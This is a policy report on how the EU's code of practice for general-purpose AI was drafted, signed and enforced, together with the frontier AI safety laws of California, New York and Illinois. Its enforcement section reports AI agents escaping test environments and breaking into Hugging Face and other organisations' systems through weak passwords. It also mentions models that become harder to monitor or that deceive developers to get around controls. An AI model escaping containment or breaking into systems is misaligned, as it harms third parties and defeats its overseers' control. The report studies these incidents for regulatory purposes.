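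There was no public draft between March and July. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported that several members of the European Parliament complained in writing that during those months most AI companies had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes to it.

### How the provisions changed

| Subject | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final text, July 2025 |
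|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | Proposed for many measures | None | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only in certain cases | For every identified risk, with exemptions | The same, with a looser exemption for similar models |
| Near-misses | Companies encouraged to report them | Known ones listed in the report on a serious incident | Only as part of a pattern linked to a serious incident |
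| Harmful manipulation | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Relevant expertise | Several team members must each meet one of three tests | The tests are only indicative |
| Standard for safeguards against misuse | State of the art | State of the art | Appropriate |
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, only where necessary |

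### The numerical targets

The December draft attached possible targets, which it called key performance indicators, to many of its measures. The most contentious concerned elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. When testing for the most severe risks, a company would have aimed to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest project unrelated to safety, or 33% as many for lesser risks. If that project had 200 engineers, the higher target would have meant about 150 engineers' worth of work on elicitation.

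Other targets were easier to meet. Large companies would have spent 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and half of the tests for the highest risks would have been reproduced.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the 75% target was a mistake. He suspected that the drafters had underestimated how large a company's biggest project can be. To comply, a company would have had to nearly double its engineering staff or cut its other work drastically. He also thought that separating safety work from other work was harmful, because companies should combine the two.

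The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March, had no numerical targets. In it, the experts explained that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many companies and would not have been enough anyway. They dropped the 10% target because companies could meet it without fulfilling its purpose, a problem they called "specification gaming".

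These are good reasons. A company could have met either target by relabelling its staff. But an official can check a percentage against timesheets, and the standard that replaced the targets, "state-of-the-art" elicitation, takes an expert to judge. The experts who drafted the code also removed a promise in the main text to roughly match the effort that companies put into their leading non-safety research. The final chapter still sets a high standard for how well companies test their models, but it doesn't fix how much they must spend on testing.

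### Outside evaluation became harder to avoid

Under the December draft, a company needed outside evaluators only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk. A company that looked for evaluators in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests, as long as it explained why.

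The experts spelled out these cases after companies objected to the first draft, partly because they feared that outside assessment could become a system of official approval before release. The experts also clarified that the report to the AI Office was due only when the model went on sale, and that companies could disagree with their evaluators.

Other participants wanted a stricter rule. interface's *Position Statement* (2025), which called the question "fiercely contested", argued for compulsory outside assessment before release. The March draft came close to this by making outside evaluation the default for every systemic risk a company identified. A company that found no evaluator had to treat the gap as added uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the March draft considerably weaker than the first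 one overall, but welcomed this change because it made outside assessment harder to avoid.

The experts made concessions to companies in the same draft. The rule would apply only from November 2025, to give the small market of evaluators time to grow. A company could also turn down an evaluator who would not agree to protect its trade secrets.

Samwald and colleagues kept the requirement in the final text but tightened some details and loosened others. The suggested length of a public call for evaluators rose from two weeks to 20 business days. The exemption for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one became easier to meet. In March, the new model had to score no higher than the earlier one on every relevant test, but the final text allows minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

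The code let companies use an older model as the comparison even if it hadn't gone through the code's process, as long as it was released before a set date. The final text also moved that date from 2 May to 10 July 2025, which made Claude Opus 4 eligible, since Anthropic had released it on 22 May.

### Three requests from an industry paper

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for outside assessment to be optional. It argued that the AI Act's preamble lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that few qualified evaluators exist. The drafters did not grant this request in the final text. The paper made three other requests that are easy to trace.

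The paper asked the drafters to leave out near-misses and limit reporting to confirmed serious incidents, because it was unclear what counted as a near-miss and the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The code had never required companies to report every near-miss. The March draft required them to list similar known near-misses when they reported a serious incident. The final text mentions near-misses only as one kind of evidence that might reveal a pattern behind an incident.

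Suppose a user gets most of the instructions for making a toxin from a model before a filter stops the conversation. If nobody is hurt, the company does not have to report it as an incident. It would include the episode in a report only if something serious happened later and the two appeared connected.

The paper proposed moving harmful manipulation to a list of risks that companies are only encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, so it is hard to measure in the model itself, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. Samwald and colleagues nevertheless kept manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Large-scale illegal discrimination, which had been on the December list, is not among the four. Companies' own policies covered manipulation least, so keeping it preserved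 one of the chapter's clearest requirements for new work.

**Evaluators' qualifications.** The March draft required several members of each evaluation team to have relevant research or engineering experience (shown, for example, by a PhD), to have designed a recognised evaluation of the risk, or to have worked for three years in a relevant field. The paper objected that no evidence linked such credentials to good evaluations, and that in large organisations one team may design a test and another run it. The final text kept almost the same list, but only as examples, so a company can use people with other backgrounds, though it may have to explain why they are competent.

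### What the code lost

The most important weakening was to the safeguards. The March draft required state-of-the-art measures to make models safe and protect them from theft, while the final text requires appropriate safety measures and adequate security. A recital brings the final requirement closer to the draft's but imposes no duty of its own.

The experts also dropped a common scale for levels of risk. In December they wanted companies to use one where possible, but they removed it in March because it conflicted with letting each company define its levels in its own way. As a result, the AI Office will find it harder to compare what different companies consider unacceptable.

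Companies also avoided a separate check, six months after each release, on whether they had followed their own frameworks. They had complained that it would create paperwork without much benefit.

The most revealing change was to the rules on publication, where the final code requires less than many of the companies were already doing. The December draft required companies to publish their frameworks and their model reports, or similar documents such as the "system cards" that many already released. Companies objected that this was burdensome and went beyond the Act. In March the experts acknowledged that publishing such documents was "already a common practice in the industry", but still limited the duty to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk.

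### Beyond the law or beyond current practice

Industry's main complaint was that the code went further than the AI Act. A week after publication, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The trade association CCIA Europe also said the final text went beyond the Act and was overly prescriptive. It conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, and complained more specifically about the copyright measures.

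Other observers thought the code required little that was new. Brundage estimated that a large company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need no more than one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the December draft's provisions on systemic risk, apart from the 75% target. He said the number could be higher, but not as high as several dozen. He noted that most of the relevant companies had already promised to take such steps. His estimate is a judgement rather than a costing, and it is of little use for companies that had not started taking those steps.

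Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, acknowledged at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the code largely matched industry best practice. If so, the Forum was describing a version that still had the numerical targets. This evidence is second-hand, and Caroli and Uuk supported the code and were arguing against delay. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted a stronger text, also thought the March draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and their commitments under international agreements.

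These views are compatible with the companies' objection, because the AI Act leaves much unspecified and a company may do voluntarily what no law clearly requires. For example, several leading developers already used outside evaluators, but the industry paper recommended that the code encourage the practice without requiring it. Once a company signs, it can't drop such a practice without explaining itself to the AI Office, so it may resist even a code that would change very little about its work this year.

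### Whether the pursuit of signatures weakened the text

Critics of the final stages of drafting thought the Commission had given the companies too much. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let the companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

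They saw no need for the Commission to give in, because companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the AI Act, and the Commission could give the code general validity or impose its own rules even if no company signed. They added that American courts might treat a refusal to sign as negligence if a model later caused harm, though that theory is untested.

The drafting history partly supports their argument. The clearest losses, on publication and on the standard for safeguards, were changes the companies wanted. Members of the European Parliament complained that public transparency measures had been removed late in the drafting and that provisions on assessing and reducing risk had been weakened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, said that the companies had "obtained important concessions".

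But companies did not get everything they asked for. The rule on outside evaluation grew stricter between December and March, and the final text kept both that rule and the duty to assess manipulation. Some of the changes had reasons unrelated to signatures. Brundage, who wanted an effective code, had also recommended scrapping the 75% target. The motives for the changes between March and July are harder to judge, because the final text has no notes like the ones the experts wrote to explain earlier revisions.

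Concessions could not have won over every company. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, a month before the March draft removed the numerical targets and five months before the final text. It was therefore not refusing because of the final wording, although Kaplan later cited that wording.

### What it costs to refuse

A stricter voluntary code will normally attract fewer signatures, but how many it loses depends on the cost of not signing. Suppose that following the code would cost a company €6 million a year, and proving compliance with the AI Act in its own way would cost €4 million. The company would refuse to sign. If refusing also meant €3 million a year in extra inspections, explanations and legal risk, the total would be €7 million and the company would sign. The drafters could then add requirements costing the company almost €1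 million more a year before it refused.

The Commission can therefore support a more demanding code by scrutinizing more closely the companies that don't sign it. When the first companies signed, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati made the opposite charge.

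In mid-2025 the consequences of refusing to sign were still uncertain, because the Commission could not impose fines for another year. A company that expected weak enforcement, or that valued the political benefit of refusing, had less reason to sign. A week before the code appeared, 46 chief executives of European companies wrote to ask for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. One of them was Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, which still signed the code.

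Google signed while warning that the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), many companies protested but signed anyway rather than risk breaking the law or damaging their reputations. The text still required outside evaluation and tests for manipulation, so the drafters may have been able to concede less.

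### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some early signatories, such as Accexible, were no longer listed, and the list gives no reason.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of support for the Safety and Security chapter, because most of the 21 signatories do not build models advanced enough to fall under it, and the Commission lets such companies choose whether to sign that chapter.

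It is more informative to look at the nine developers whose safety practices the Future of Life Institute compared in 2026.

| Developer | Published safety framework by June 2026 | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed, through Google |
| xAI | Yes | Signed this chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral | No | Signed |
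| DeepSeek | No | Not on the list |
| Alibaba | No | Not on the list |
| Z.ai | No | Not on the list |

Four of the five developers with a published framework signed, but only one of the four without a framework did. The chapter therefore mostly attracted companies that already did much of what it requires, rather than those that would have had to change most. Mistral, which signed without a framework, is the only European company of the nine, so it may have had more to lose from a poor relationship with the Commission. Meta had a framework and refused to sign, so existing practice does not explain every decision.

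xAI accepted the safety chapter, which has the heaviest duties, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it must now meet its obligations in those areas by other means. Since companies cannot pick individual measures within a chapter, xAI took on the same duties to use outside evaluators and to test for manipulation as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its choice runs against the idea that strict safety rules drive companies away.

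## The EU code in use: enforcement and what companies changed

Companies that signed the EU code in the summer of 2025 had a year before anyone could penalise them for ignoring it. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent several rounds of questions but had not fined anyone under these rules.

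### What the Commission's approval covers

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code was adequate. The AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed. The opinion concerns the code's text and does not certify any company. Signatories still have to carry out the measures, and the Commission can find that a signatory did too little.

EUbusiness reported that the Commission's AI Office would also help providers by working closely with them in the first year, particularly with those that followed the code. The signatories set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission.

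A model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 does not have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This makes the code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models more generous, because until then a company can compare a new model with an old one that has never had to meet the Act's requirements.

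The cooperative approach produced little information from the largest companies. In March 2026, nearly eight months after the duties began, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information. This information included the summary of training data that the Act requires them to publish.

### Powers and fines

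According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It would normally start with a request for information. According to legal commentary republished on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers. The commentary adds that if the answers are inadequate, the Office can test the model itself and then require changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

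A company that ignores a first request will receive a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. For a leading developer, losing the right to sell its best model in the EU might cost more than the fine. The penalties are for breaches of the AI Act, so they apply to companies whether or not they signed the code.

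The Office has few people to use these powers. In the months before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By comparison, the American nuclear industry's inspection body sends 15 to 20 people to a single plant. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

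People outside the AI Office can fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the Office, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Such tips can matter more than formal inspection. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the regulator ordered a shutdown a week after control room engineers told it what they had seen.

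### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, said they concerned copyright and the safety and security of models (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). He did not name the recipients, but they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

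The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv and Borak had both reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that weekend.

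Virkkunen told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models, physically and against hacking, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers all three subjects. Companies publish little about them, so the AI Office could learn things from the answers that no outside scorecard can measure.

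Not every provider received the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55 of the Act.

The requests on training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of what they trained their models on, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A missing summary is easy to spot, but judging a company's defences against theft takes experts and confidential evidence.

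Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists, in November, that using outside experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This claim could matter more than the requests. The Act does not clearly require outsiders to do the testing, although the code makes it the default.

A remark to journalists does not settle what the law means. But if the AI Office applies the same reading in a formal case, Meta and other companies that refused to sign the code would also need outside evaluators. The code would then have raised the standard for the whole industry by shaping how officials interpret the Act.

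### From questions to a possible investigation

The Office soon had specific security breaches to ask about. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

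On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

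In October, news emerged that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By early November every company had answered the August questions, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

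The companies replied on 24 November, KultureGeek reported. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The case could depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a company's own tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree on this. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Commission guidelines, which METR quotes in a template for company frameworks, support that argument. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins when its main training run starts, and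 its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on.

The code is clearer than the Act here, because its Safety and Security chapter covers models that signatories are still developing or using themselves. Both companies signed it. But fines depend on the Act, so if a court decided that the Act does not cover these tests, a signatory could break this part of the code without risking a fine.

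Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The chapter's reporting deadlines do little good if a company has not noticed the incident.

### Whether companies behave differently

Companies had more than a year to adapt between the code's publication and the start of enforcement. The evidence about the largest developers is mixed.

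| Subject | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No company's framework fully covered the code's four risks | Anthropic's compliance framework has risk tiers for all four; OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 mentions no manipulation tests |
| Longest pre-release access that Google DeepMind gave an outside evaluator | Three to five weeks | Two to three weeks |
| Outside testing at xAI | February draft promised outside tests of its safeguards | No documented outside testing before release |
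| Senior risk officer | Anthropic had one, OpenAI did not | Anthropic alone among nine developers |
| Companies describing how they brought out a model's full abilities | Three | Five, to varying degrees, including Meta |
| Incident reports to the AI Office | The duty began in August | OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents |

The best evidence that the code changed what companies' own policies cover comes from manipulation, which those policies had covered least. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it to its revised framework in September 2025, two months after the code's final text. Anthropic included it in the compliance framework it published that December. Both companies had signed the code, although either might have added manipulation anyway.

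In April 2025, a month after the code's third draft listed manipulation as a risk companies must assess, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It signed the code that summer, but its later report on GPT-5.5 mentioned no tests for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office an assessment that the public cannot see, so the omission does not prove a breach.

The published evidence shows little movement towards the code on outside testing and risk governance, even at companies that signed it. These practices might have been worse without the code, but they still fall short of what it describes.

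Meta refused to sign the code, which makes it the closest thing to a comparison group. In 2026 it described in detail its methods for bringing out a model's abilities, which it had not done in 2025. Competition, outside scorecards and American laws can therefore produce some of the same improvements. But one company is not enough to tell how much of the signatories' progress would have happened without the code. The Act also binds Meta, so the comparison cannot show the effect of the law itself.

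Some of what the code produced is paperwork. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. Such an account helps regulators, but a company can write one without running any new tests.

Paperwork can still change what a company does, because a company that has to explain to officials why a risk is acceptable may discover that it has no good explanation. That effect would show up first in the Model Reports, which companies send to the AI Office but need not publish in full. Mistral had not published a framework when it signed the chapter, but it may have given the Office a complete one privately.

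The clearest change is that companies now answer to a public authority. Large providers hesitated to share information in March 2026, but every company that received the August questions had replied by early November. OpenAI and Anthropic also report incidents to an office that had no power over them two years earlier. These changes result more from the Act's sanctions than from anything distinctive in the code.

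OpenAI made the largest visible change in how a developer handled its models in 2026, when it paused twice and tightened containment. The code did not prompt these changes, since OpenAI acted only after its agents had escaped, although the code already required signatories to guard against models copying themselves to outside systems.

### METR's template

A company that wanted to comply cheaply could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it as if it were an imaginary developer and left gaps for a real one to fill in. METR based the August version mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. By November it had added California's law on advanced AI and marked which passages came from the code, which from the California law and which from neither.

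METR supplied example limits because the code leaves companies to set their own. Its example limit for hacking is reached when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, METR's imaginary company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

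For loss of control, METR's template sets one limit for models that can speed up AI research and another for models that could sabotage the company's own safety work. Before using a model above the research limit internally, the company must get a governance board and an outside organisation to approve a safety case. The template gives the least help on harmful manipulation, the risk where companies had the least to copy. METR left that limit blank and told companies to define a measurable one.

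The biology limit shows how quickly such a document can become outdated. It covers models that could help non-experts make weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already treated some of their models as possibly past that limit. The code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached, so those three could not have copied the section unchanged and would have needed to write a higher tier.

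In the November version of the template, METR wrote that it did not believe the document was "state-of-the-art" or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the same text if there were no regulatory requirements. The chapter's first commitment requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company could adopt the template, cover nearly every heading in the chapter and still fall short of that commitment.

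METR's doubts also suggest that more regulation does not always lead to better safety documents. METR's last qualification implies that regulation led it to write a different framework from the one it would have chosen. Some of the difference may be harmless structure that helps officials find information. But staff who spend time fitting a document to a legal template have less time for testing, and officials cannot tell from the template whether the tests were done.

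### How the requirements can change after signing

Because the code refers to the state of the art, officials can make it more demanding by interpreting it. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interpreted Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

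Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk into overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking it. The report interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and takes account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for the measure.

The checklist could raise the standard expected of companies in practice because the report also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, which gives officials a benchmark that AI companies did not set. The report does not amend the code, and a company may organise itself differently, but it would probably have to explain why its arrangement works as well as the checklist's.

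The signatories can influence how the code is interpreted through a taskforce made up of the companies themselves and chaired by the AI Office. This can produce practical answers quickly, but it could also let members interpret a demanding requirement as whatever they already do. The disinformation code's task force includes fact-checkers and campaigners as well as platforms, so there are at least members who can challenge the companies' interpretations.

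Once a harmonised standard covers these duties, companies that follow it will gain a presumption of conformity, which the code cannot give. Companies would have little reason to keep to the code if the standard were easier, and they might accept the extra work of a harder standard to gain certainty. Either way, standards bodies would largely decide how much the Act requires. A standard is also slower to revise than an interpretation, and a fixed list of tests could soon become outdated as models change.

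The code is due for review at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. The drafters will then be negotiating with companies that have seen enforcement. Companies deciding whether to sign will be able to compare the treatment of signatories with that of Meta, which did not sign, a comparison that was not possible in 2025.

Early signs give companies little reason to fear refusing to sign the code. The Commission has publicly named only OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, as companies it has questioned about incidents, although Borak lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. The Commission may be questioning Meta privately, and the Act applies to Meta even though it did not sign. But if refusing to sign turns out to have no consequences, the drafters of the next version will find it harder to ask more of companies.

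In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, a coalition of campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to press all providers harder and to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. The coalition also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's planned test environments would let it check some of those results, but not whether a company's board reads its risk reports or how long a thief would need to reach the company's model weights.

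## US state laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

The EU code lets companies set many of their own limits but is strict about how they measure risk. California, New York and Illinois prescribe much less. Each state requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. A developer's obligations therefore depend mostly on what it has written in its framework. Unlike the EU code, which Meta opted out of, the state laws apply to every developer that meets their size thresholds.

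### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" without any law. It acted because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore mostly codifies existing practice, and its main change is that a company can now be fined for not following its own framework.

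The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only these companies can be fined.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to assess.

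SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it then needs, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law does not specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be.

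The first of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requires much less than the EU code's similar-sounding reference to the state of the art. A company could write that it reviews new standards every year and adopts those it finds useful. But if it promises to follow a particular standard, it has bound itself to that standard.

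California requires companies to review their frameworks every year. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The EU code requires no Model Report for a model used only internally, so California's rule is broader here.

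Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed, if the harm is catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception must have happened outside a test meant to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the reported damage was to computer systems, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 may depend on whether the agents deceived the company. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

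The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

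The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

Lawmakers had considered tougher rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A draft of SB 53 that the committee analysed in July 2025 required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted law does not require audits. Other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

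### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version left out the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections.

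The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects in almost the same words. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each of them, which should make an evasive framework easier to challenge. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must also register with the state and pay a share of the cost of supervising them.

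New York is building more capacity to review the frameworks than the other two states appear to have. A new office will administer the law, and a state research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks and will also evaluate AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reviewers could tell a company that its framework is thin, but the Act does not list having a detailed but lax framework as a violation.

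Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's annual audit as a first among the states.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Removed during drafting | Removed after the first version passed | Every year from 2028 |
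| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. California's SB 53 already requires one, so Illinois's audit requirement is the more important difference.

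### Why it is safer to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to make fewer promises and to word them loosely. Suppose two companies each give outside experts two weeks to test a new model. One promised four weeks in its framework, while the other wrote that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. Only the first has broken its framework and could be fined, although both models had the same amount of testing.

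Something similar happened under the EU's disinformation code, when LinkedIn dropped several measures months before audits of its commitments were due to begin, citing "auditing challenges".

It is harder to tell how far SB 53 has changed AI companies' frameworks. The most visible response is that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate compliance documents. Anthropic published its document just before SB 53 took effect, and the figures it uses to define a catastrophe closely follow the statute's.

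Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework probably leaves the state with less to enforce. Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to SB 53 when it weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, but a company that keeps its most ambitious promises outside its legal framework can argue that breaking them is not a violation. The voluntary policy is still subject to SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

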